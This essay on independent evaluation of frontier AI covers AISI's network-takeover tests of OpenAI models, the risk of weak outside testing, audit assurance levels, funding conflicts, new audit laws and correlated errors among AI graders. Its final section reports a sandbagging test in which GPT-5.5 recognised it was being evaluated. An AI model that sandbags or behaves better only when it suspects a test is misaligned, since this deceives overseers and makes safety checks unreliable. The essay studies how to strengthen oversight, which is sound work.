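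AISI's test was only partly independent. AISI used its own network, but it relied on OpenAI's definition of Critical and tested a checkpoint that OpenAI supplied. AISI could also have known which answer to expect, because OpenAI had said before GPT-6 Astra's release that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. But AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer, so the testers are unlikely to have steered the test toward the model's success.

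AISI tested Astra with its safeguards switched off, so the test provides no evidence about how well they work. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The case for releasing Astra depends heavily on these safeguards because OpenAI rates the model Critical. A reader who hears that a government institute has "confirmed OpenAI's assessment" could easily assume that AISI had confirmed the refusal rate too.

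The claim AISI confirmed was also a claim of danger, which a handful of successes can establish. The claim about GPT-5.6 Sol is closer to the usual safety claim. OpenAI had rated Sol High, the level below Critical, and its failure on Zero Energy is consistent with that rating. But AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI's tests on the same network could therefore strongly support a Critical rating but only modestly support a lower one.

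### When the outsider's test is too weak

The most serious objection to independent confirmation is that it can make matters worse. A developer's staff may have worked with a model for months and know which prompts, tools and settings bring out its best performance, while an outsider may have only days. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, and the median run took more than 15 hours, which left little time to read the logs, improve the harness and try again.

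If an outsider elicits the model poorly, the model will do badly on the test, and the public will hear that an independent body has confirmed its safety. Suppose Larkfield fixes its test and gets 57, just above its threshold of 55. An assessor with an inferior harness then gets 45. The assessor shares nothing with Larkfield that could have caused an error, so its test meets the definition of the third tier, but its measurement is worse than Larkfield's. Because weak elicitation always lowers the score, two teams can make unrelated mistakes and both conclude that a dangerous model is safe.

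OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a "measurement failure" and gives outside evaluators specific guidance on getting the most out of its models. It asks for a baseline run in Codex as a "common floor", since Codex is closer to what users have than a bare connection to the model. Strong outside elicitation can only make OpenAI's models look more dangerous, so the policy is hard to explain as an attempt to get flattering results.

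Still, OpenAI and the assessor share the guidance and the harness. OpenAI can pass on only the techniques it knows about, so if it has overlooked a better way to use the model, an assessor who follows its guidance closely will overlook it too. As a developer's help gets stronger, the outsider's result becomes less useful for finding errors in the developer's own elicitation.

The conflict is less severe if the help adds to what the assessor tries and doesn't replace it. A baseline in Codex does no harm to an assessor who also uses a different harness, but an assessor with time for only one harness will probably use the one OpenAI asked for. Assessors can therefore run their tasks with the developer's setup and with their own, and report both. For a claim that a model *cannot* do something, the results would mean the following:

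| Developer's setup | Assessor's setup | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Model fails | Model fails | The claim has some support, but only up to the strength of the better setup |
| Model fails | Model succeeds | The claim is false, and the developer's setup hid the ability |
| Model succeeds | Model fails | The claim is false, and the assessor's setup was too weak |
| Model succeeds | Model succeeds | The claim is false |

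An assessor would miss the error in the second row by using only the developer's setup, and the error in the third by using only their own. Each score is a lower bound on what the model can do, so the higher one is the better estimate, provided the success was genuine.

The extra runs may cost little compared with five months of building. Twelve more attempts on Zero Energy would come to about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. Time is the bigger constraint. Once assessors have read the developer's guidance, their own setup is likely to resemble it. They can avoid this by running their own setup first, but if the developer gives them only four days, they may have to choose between an independent attempt and a strong one.

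When testing claims about safeguards, assessors should say which kind of attacker each setup represents, because a safeguard that stops one kind may not stop another. The strongest setup isn't automatically the right one. OpenAI points out that a test with too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is. A criminal also wouldn't normally have the developer's private advice on how to get the best from the model.

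If the model fails in both setups, the assessor still needs some evidence that the setups were good enough. One check is to test them with a model already known to succeed. GPT-6 Astra has taken over Zero Energy, so AISI can run it there in any new harness. If Astra fails, the harness is probably at fault. If it succeeds, a later model's failure in that harness is more informative, though the later model may need different prompts or tools to perform at its best.

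## Who the assessor is: money, control and access

Suppose Larkfield hires a security firm that builds its own network, writes its own harness and finds that the model can take over the network. The firm has avoided every technical error in Larkfield's test. But if the contract lets Larkfield decide what the firm publishes, the public may never learn the result.

Independence of method means that two tests share nothing technical that could give both the same error. Independence of the assessor means that the people who run the second test can report an unwelcome result without losing their income, their access or their right to publish. Either can exist without the other:

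| Who tests | With Larkfield's method | With a different method |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's staff | Repeat the error, and Larkfield controls the result | Can find the error, but Larkfield controls the result |
| A firm outside Larkfield's control | Repeats the error, but can publish what it finds | Can find the error and publish it |

Readers are likely to overrate the bottom-left case, because the report would carry an independent name along with Larkfield's original error.

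Control over publication can do as much damage as a bad method. In the Larkfield example, the model's true score on the cyber tasks is 60 and the danger threshold is 55. Suppose outside firms test the model by unbiased methods, each with the 4.3-point standard error of a single run in one laboratory. One firm then has about a 12% chance of getting a score below the threshold by luck. If Larkfield hires five firms and publishes only the lowest score, the chance of a falsely reassuring report rises to nearly half, even though every firm worked honestly and independently of the others.

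### What older fields require

Laboratories, inspectors and engineers have defined grades of independence for assessors, and most of their definitions allow the assessor to work for the company being assessed.

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires *impartiality*, defined as the presence of objectivity. A laboratory must keep checking for relationships that threaten its impartiality, such as ownership, shared staff, finances and contracts, and show how it removes or reduces each threat. It may still belong to the manufacturer whose products it tests, so Larkfield's own test team could in principle qualify if it also met the standard's competence requirements.

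The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, sorts them by their position:

- Type A is independent of everyone involved. It does not design, make, sell, own or use the items it inspects, and has no ownership links to an organization that does.
- Type B is a separate, identifiable part of an organization that makes or uses the items, and it inspects only for that organization.
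- Type C also belongs to such an organization, but it need not be a separate part and may inspect for outside customers. The same person may not both make and inspect an item.

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems, software and hardware, instead divides independence into three kinds. *Technical* independence means the checkers did not develop the system. They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools where they can. If a tool is too expensive to duplicate, they test it for errors that could hide faults in the system. *Managerial* independence means a separate organization chooses what to examine, how and when, and can report its findings without the developers' approval. *Financial* independence means the developers do not control the checkers' budget, so they cannot stop an unwelcome analysis by cutting its funding.

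Technical independence is the closest of the three kinds to independence of method, while the other two concern the assessor. IEEE 1012 also describes arrangements that have some kinds of independence without others. In its "integrated" form, the checkers lose some technical independence because they work closely with the developers, but they keep the other two kinds in full.

Car makers use a simpler scale. ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, sets the required distance between the person who did the work and the person who checks it:

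| Level | Who checks |
|---|---|
| I0 | A different person, if the check takes place (the standard only recommends it) |
| I1 | A different person |
| I2 | Someone from a different team, who does not report to the same direct superior |
| I3 | Someone from a different department or organization, independent in management, resources and authority to release the product |

The required level of independence rises with the danger. For systems in the highest risk class, the overall safety assessment has to meet I3, the top of this scale. But another department of the same company can meet I3, so Larkfield could reach it without hiring anyone from outside.

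A car company's internal assessors can rely on test methods agreed over decades, and a regulator can recall the car if they make a mistake. AI companies have no such established methods and no regulator with a similar power, which is a good reason to hold the people who check them to stricter requirements.

### Four levels of assurance

Outside audits of AI companies can go to very different depths. A January 2026 proposal grades them in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence an audit can justify:

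| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an ordinary connection, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards and policy | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
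| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Also samples of training and test logs, unredacted safety documents, interviews across the company | Negligence; favorable results picked from many | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Also the model's internal workings, and any system, process or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion |
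| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also hardware checks, inspections at short notice, several separately chosen audit teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The proposal estimates, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could each cost several million dollars a year. Computing is probably a small part of these costs, since AISI's runs on its hardest network typically cost a few hundred dollars each. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time.

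These levels do not match the three tiers of confirmation. At AAL-1, auditors already run their own private tests, which is a third-tier method. At AAL-2, they also reproduce a sample of the company's internal evaluations, which is a second-tier method at most. The higher level adds this weaker method to check whether the company ran its tests as it described them, which the private tests do not check.

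At Larkfield, such a rerun would rule out fraud and cherry-picking but would not reveal the deleted passwords. The auditor would be more likely to find them through the other things AAL-2 provides, such as the test logs and several months to read them.

Few companies promise to let outsiders repeat their tests. OpenAI's safety framework, which sets out how the company handles severe risks, scored low for third-party replication in a 2025 rating. The rating covers written commitments, and OpenAI allowed more than it had promised when AISI tested the Astra models. But outsiders who have access only by invitation can't count on getting it for the next model.

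The independence requirements also get stricter with the level. AAL-1 requires only that conflicts of interest be disclosed. AAL-2 adds waiting periods for people who move between a company and its auditor, and limits how much an auditor can depend on one client. From AAL-3 on, the audit's funding must come from someone other than the audited company. Only AAL-4 explicitly requires several teams that share no dependencies. A company could therefore pass a demanding AAL-3 audit even if all its auditors used the same faulty harness.

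Unlike a test of a single model, the proposal's audits also cover the whole company. An auditor could assess the flagship product correctly but miss, for example, a more capable model with fewer safeguards that the company uses internally. The same model can also become more dangerous when the company gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter, so under the proposal an audit's conclusions would expire when something important changes.

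### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations responded with an open letter, published as the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is an association of evaluation organizations, and the signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI scientists. They set five conditions:

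1. **Independence.** AI companies do not own or govern the evaluators and have no other significant business with them. Evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose their conflicts of interest and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
2. **Several evaluators.** Each company takes in more than one organization, with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
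3. **Transparency.** Evaluators can speak to the company's board without a filter and publish their findings, methods and terms of access. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time and on listed grounds, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Companies do not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
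5. **Access.** Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and rooms as the senior employees who do comparable work, and can talk to staff in private.

The second and fourth conditions address weaknesses that disclosure alone can't fix. If Larkfield has one evaluator, it can end the contract after a bad report and say they disagreed about methods. That explanation is much harder to believe if three evaluators reach the same conclusion.

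The fifth condition can undermine independence of method, because an evaluator with the same tools as Larkfield's staff can easily end up using Larkfield's harness. IEEE 1012 uses the word "embedded" for its least independent arrangement, in which the checkers come from the development organization and work side by side with the developers. The letter's conditions rule out evaluators who come from Larkfield, but do not prevent evaluators from working side by side with its developers.

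Still, someone inside the company can discover things that no outside test would reveal, such as a discarded run or an unannounced internal model. An embedded evaluator can also use their access to learn how Larkfield's test works and then build a different one. The signatories call embedding a complement to broader outside scrutiny. Several of them have a stake in these terms because they lead organizations that companies might hire under them, though the conditions would also restrict their own business.

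### The rules at the end of 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed under a voluntary White House accord to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that, by the same date, each company is also to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

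The auditors have no deadline to finish. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post, their job is "to monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models or reading the company's own reports on them. How much an auditor can discover will depend on contracts that the companies presumably negotiate themselves.

Illinois has gone further. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. From January 1, 2028, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models must hire an auditor every year. A company that fails to do so faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

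The law and the open letter handle the assessor's independence differently:

| | Open letter | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | No ownership or control by AI companies | Neither side has a financial interest in the other |
| Payment | Must not depend on findings | May come from the developer, but must not depend on results |
| Publication | Evaluator publishes, with limited redactions | Developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days |
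| Access | Equal to that of senior staff | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit |

The access rule comes from the version of an Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, that the state Senate passed. It gives auditors unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, but lets the developer restrict note taking and require auditors to read documents on its premises.

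The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, mainly by writing a safety framework, publishing it and following it. Suppose Larkfield's framework promises ten attempts at a network test, with 10 million tokens each, before every release. An auditor could confirm that Larkfield made the ten attempts and sign a clean report without running the model. The Senate's text also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Larkfield believed its test result, so its mistake might not break the law.

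Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins, to find and fix problems. This is sensible, but it would also show a developer which auditors are lenient before it has to publish anything.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that a developer may follow an equivalent federal regime instead of the Illinois law, but only if that regime also requires independent audits. California and New York have similar safety laws without an audit requirement.

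California has since started to regulate the auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two laws that the state's governor signed in September 2026. SB 813 directs a state agency to develop standards for "independent verification organizations", bodies that assess AI systems. The framework is voluntary, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

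Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta had not signed it at the start of 2026. The code requires signatories to have outside evaluations in addition to their own, unless they cannot find qualified evaluators. This exception could matter in practice because there are few evaluators. At the start of 2026, METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and perhaps a few hundred people worldwide worked full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI.

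A legal duty to hire an assessor can also cover too little to have much effect. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The Center, a technology policy non-profit, warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public.

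### Auditors on the developer's payroll

Philanthropists, governments and AI companies all now fund outside evaluation. The most disputed funding question is whether the companies should pay their own auditors, and even people who want more audits disagree about it.

The practical argument for company payment is that the companies have the money and cause the expense. One AAL-2 audit a year for each of the six signatories of the White House accord would cost at least $6 million in total, a trivial sum for them but a large one for a non-profit. Company payment is also normal elsewhere. Accounting firms charge the corporations whose books they check, and an auditor with many clients can afford to lose one.

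The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, adds that auditors have a reputation to protect. It cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the fraudulent accounts of Enron, an energy company. But Andersen approved those accounts even though its reputation was just as much at stake at the time. Its collapse shows that the market can punish a bad auditor once the fraud is public, which in AI might be after the harm the audit was supposed to prevent.

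The main objection is that an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result. The Illinois law and the open letter both rule out fees that depend on the result, but neither guarantees that a critical auditor will be hired again. The letter does call for funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

The best evidence on how choosing and paying assessors affects their reports comes from pollution audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other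 people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the new source of payment. Rechecking may have mattered a great deal, but it is easier to recheck a chimney reading than a claim that a model *cannot* do something, because an AI auditor who stops searching early leaves no false reading to catch. If anything, this makes the choice of auditor more important in AI than it was in Gujarat.

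The small number of frontier companies also makes financial independence harder. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for the six signatories, and equally for each, would get about 17% of its fees from each one, so it would need other kinds of clients to stay under either limit.

Several alternatives would keep a company from choosing the auditor it pays. Insurers could pay for audits, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but they would care mainly about the losses they cover. Companies could also pay a levy into a fund that a regulator or an independent body uses to hire auditors. The levy is closest to what worked in Gujarat, and it keeps the practical advantage of using the companies' money.

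However, whoever controls the fund could put pressure on the auditors. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. An evaluator with no financial ties to AI companies can therefore still face pressure from people with an interest in its findings, though this doesn't show that anyone has altered a test result.

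### Ties and leanings

Personal connections raise similar worries. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. Critics have also singled out evaluators, including people at METR, for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Many of its members see advanced AI as a grave danger.

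METR's investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face drew a complaint because one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, and that METR takes no funding from frontier labs. An Anthropic employee has also recently moved to METR.

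AI companies and safety officials defended the evaluators, telling Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. Someone who has spent years getting the best out of these models is less likely to miss what they can do. A rule that excluded everyone with a former colleague at a lab might produce fully independent assessors who lack the experience to run reliable tests.

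An evaluator who is friendly with a company may be too easy on it, while one who believes AI is very dangerous may exaggerate what a test shows. These opposite biases could partly cancel out in the same person, but nobody can measure either one, so relying on this would be unwise.

An evaluator's bias also matters more when the evaluator reports finding no problems, because others can check a reported problem more easily than a failed search. Ties to the developer are therefore a bigger concern for claims of safety. When a skilled evaluator who is worried about AI risk finds nothing, that is unusually good evidence.

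Disclosure helps readers make this adjustment. The Illinois audit report must list the people who did the audit and their conflicts of interest. But disclosure doesn't remove a conflict, and if every qualified person has one, readers learn only that the field is small. Hiring several evaluators with different connections is more useful, because readers can then see whether their conclusions differ in line with those connections.

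### A rival as assessor

A competitor has the skill and computing power to test a frontier model, and doesn't need the developer's money. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August.

OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests. It also reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better overall, a finding that is more credible because it came from a competitor.

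Each company used a method that the other had not designed, so the exercise was largely independent in method. The assessors' independence is harder to judge. A company gains if its rival looks unsafe, but it may hold back if the rival is about to publish results on the company's models. Anthropic had developed its tests mainly on Claude and acknowledged that it knew less about how to work with OpenAI's models, so differences in scores could partly reflect its greater familiarity with Claude.

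Access is the greater obstacle, because neither company would readily let a competitor examine an unreleased model or its internal logs, which an AAL-2 auditor would need. That same summer, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of use, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. Curi reports that Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, which some people consider unlikely because competition is so fierce.

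Rivals are most useful for finding flaws, because they have a strong incentive to search hard and others can verify what they find. If a rival finds nothing, readers also need to know that the two companies had not agreed, even tacitly, to go easy on each other.

### What companies do with the findings

Even a well-paid, independent assessor with full access can be ignored. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and evaluation organizations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 1,120 distinct findings and classified 211 as adverse results about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible safety hazard.

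Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response publicly documented by the company. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company explicitly linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

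The 86% may include findings that companies acted on, because the study counts a fix as no response if the company didn't announce it or didn't credit the outsider who found the problem. Security companies often have good reasons to keep quiet about flaws, but an unannounced fix is of little use to the public because no one outside the company can check whether it worked. The study's lead author, Stephen Casper, had already publicly supported stronger outside oversight by signing the open letter on embedded evaluators. However, the counting rules are explicit enough that someone with other views could repeat the count.

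The Belfer Center compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. It recommends formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up, modeled on those fields. The Illinois law takes a small step in this direction. If a developer has departed from the law's requirements, its auditor must explain how and recommend improvements, and the developer must publish the report. But the law's section on audits does not require the developer to follow the recommendations or anyone to retest the model.

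## How much agreement between two tests is worth

When an outside test agrees with the developer's, a safety claim normally becomes more believable. How much more depends on what the outside test would have shown if the claim were false. Larkfield's test harness loses the passwords, so a rerun will agree with the first run whether or not the model is dangerous. That agreement is therefore almost no evidence that the model is safe.

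From here on, a model "passes" a test when the result supports the claim that the model is safe. Larkfield's model passes if it does not manage to take over the network.

### Why a second pass may add little

1. A pass supports the claim that a model is safe only if safe models are more likely to pass than unsafe ones. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the *likelihood ratio*, measures how strong the support is.
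2. After one pass, the only unsafe models still worth worrying about are those that would have passed too.
3. Something made those unsafe models pass. It may have been luck, or a fault such as a broken task or a weak harness.
4. If the second test has the same fault, they will probably pass again.

Passing a second test supports the claim that a model is safe only to the extent that an unsafe model which had passed the first test would be likely to fail the second.

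Bayes' rule puts numbers on this:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader is 80% confident that a model is safe, which means odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also, for illustration, that 95% of safe models pass the test and 30% of unsafe ones do. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, so one pass raises the odds to about 12.7 to 1 and the reader's confidence to about 93%.

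The second test is easier to follow with whole models. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 800 are safe and 200 are unsafe. The first test passes 760 of the safe ones and 60 of the unsafe ones. If safe models again pass 95% of the time, the value of the second test depends on how many of those 60 it lets through:

| Chance that an unsafe model passes again | Safe models that pass twice | Unsafe models that pass twice | Confidence after a second pass | Confidence if the second test is a fail |
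|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 722 | 57 | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| 60% | 722 | 36 | 95.3% | 61.3% |
| 30% | 722 | 18 | 97.6% | 47.5% |

A self-rerun of a test with a lasting fault is close to the 95% case. In the 60% case, the second test removes some causes of false passes, as a good rerun in a second environment might. In the 30% case, the first result doesn't help predict how an unsafe model will do on the second test, which is what full independence means. Real tests may not match these figures. A self-rerun does better than the 95% case if luck caused many of the false passes, and an outside body that uses the developer's harness may do much worse than the 30% case.

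Passing a test can raise the reader's confidence in a model only if failing it would have lowered that confidence. Before paying for a second test, an assessor can ask how much a fail would worry them. If they would dismiss a fail as a glitch, a pass shouldn't reassure them much either.

Raising the probability that the model is safe from 93% to 98% cuts the probability that it is unsafe from 7.3% to 2.4%. The effect also depends on the starting point. A reader who began at 50% would be at 76% after one pass and at 76%, 83% or 91% after a second, depending on how independent the two tests are.

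Nobody knows the real figures for a frontier safety test. To measure how often unsafe models pass a second time, evaluators would need many models they already know to be unsafe, and they have few. Instead, they estimate the number by judging how two tests could go wrong together, and they tend to be too optimistic.

### Separate teams, same mistakes

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes the majority answer. Software engineers who used this method assumed that teams with no contact would make unrelated mistakes. Some engineers also proposed checking safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and assuming that the output was right wherever they agreed. A reader who trusts a safety claim because two tests agree is making the same inference.

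Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, each wrote a program from the same specification, which was to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. They accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests, and they used a different 200 for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had checked with great care.

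The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together. Even a program from Virginia and one from California failed together on 325 inputs, when about two would be expected by chance.

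About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others remembered only one of the two cases in which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people get them wrong in the same way, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones. They did not think the specification caused the shared faults.

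The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. But the most experienced real-time programmer among them shared several faults with others. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

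Agreement between two programs was still useful evidence. According to the published counts, when one program failed, another picked at random failed on the same input about 1.8% of the time. That is roughly 36 times the rate expected if failures were independent, but comparing two programs would still have exposed more than 98% of the failures. Assuming independence is most harmful when someone multiplies two error rates to get a very small probability. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption at the level of reliability life-critical software needs. An assessor who multiplies error rates to show that a catastrophe is very unlikely has the same problem.

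### Language models that err together

Writing many versions of a program used to be expensive. Language models have made it cheap, and people are experimenting with it again, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). An assessor could likewise have several AI models write new harnesses or grade the same outputs. Using several models is better than using one only if they make different mistakes.

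Different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them. An assessor who picks models from different companies may therefore get less variety than they expect.

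Some of this agreement would occur anyway, because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others and a mistake in the answer key makes every good model look wrong in the same way. But the pattern also appears in forecasting, where there is no list of answers to choose from. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

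Evaluators who don't trust a single AI grader sometimes use a panel. If a panel has *k* graders and the average correlation between their errors is *ρ*, it is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent graders. As the panel grows, this figure approaches 1/*ρ*, so at a correlation of 0.4 even a hundred graders are worth no more than 2.5.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent models of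 the same accuracy.

Using better graders does not solve the problem of shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) first tested ten graders, using five small open models with two prompts each, and found them worth about 3.5 independent graders. They then tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each was right more than 90% of the time on a general test, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent graders would, and the three were worth about 1.4 independent graders. On 300 examples from a safety dataset, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less than their individual average of 71%.

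The figure for the strongest graders may somewhat overstate their shared error. If a reference label is wrong, three good graders will all disagree with it and appear to have erred together. Hossain and colleagues found that random mistakes in the labels made little difference to the results for the ten weaker graders, but results for graders that rarely err are more sensitive to them.

Adding weaker models to a panel of graders can help because they make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier graders with five small open ones. On the safety examples, this panel was worth 3.1 independent graders, and its majority was right 71% of the time. But on the general test, the panel was less accurate than the three strong graders alone, so an assessor may have to give up some accuracy to get more independent evidence.

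### Graders that favor their relatives

A grader that shares a model's misconception will mark the model's wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that AI graders overrated models weaker than themselves for this reason, especially models from the same company. The graders also underrated models stronger than themselves, because a grader that gets a question wrong gives no credit for the right answer. For a test of dangerous knowledge, the second error is more worrying because it makes a very capable model look safer than it is.

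Graders may also prefer text written by models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used four families of open models to judge pairs of answers, with no model judging its own. A strong family wins often under any judge, so the researchers compared how different judges rated the same family's answers. Judges gave their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave it, and the effect remained after the researchers controlled for quality, including with human ratings. The effect seems to come partly from familiarity. Judges predicted their own family's text more easily, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

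In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical study, AI judges ranked eight answers to each question. They ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than other judges did, though some of those answers were the judge's own.

Other studies found little or no such bias. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, frontier models showed no strong tendency to pass their own family's responses. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no family effect once human scores are the baseline. The bias evidently depends on the models and the task, so an assessor has to measure it, for instance by having people mark a sample of the same outputs. Its effect also depends on the claim being tested, since leniency makes a model look safer on a test of honesty but more dangerous on a test of hacking.

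### When the model recognizes the test

All three tiers test the same model, so if it recognizes tests and behaves better in them, the tiers' results can agree and still be wrong.

Apollo Research's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5 shows how hard this is to avoid. The model had an incentive to score below 50% but scored 99.6%. It voiced clear suspicion that it was in an alignment test in 52% of those samples, and in none of the comparison samples without the incentive. According to OpenAI, the model sometimes mentioned a "sandbagging/deception eval" in its reasoning.

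The comparison suggests that the model could tell from the incentive that it was being tested. Any other assessor testing for sandbagging also has to give the model a reason to underperform, so even a completely new test could easily contain the same clue.

Without the comparison, nobody could have told whether GPT-5.5 was suspicious of the incentive or of everything. In a 2025 critique, AISI wrote that many tests for scheming have lacked such a control, and it also criticized anecdotal evidence and exaggerated interpretations. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes researchers who replied that the criticism applied only to some studies, as AISI had acknowledged. Separate teams can share research habits too, so two studies without a control may agree that a model misbehaves and both be wrong about why.

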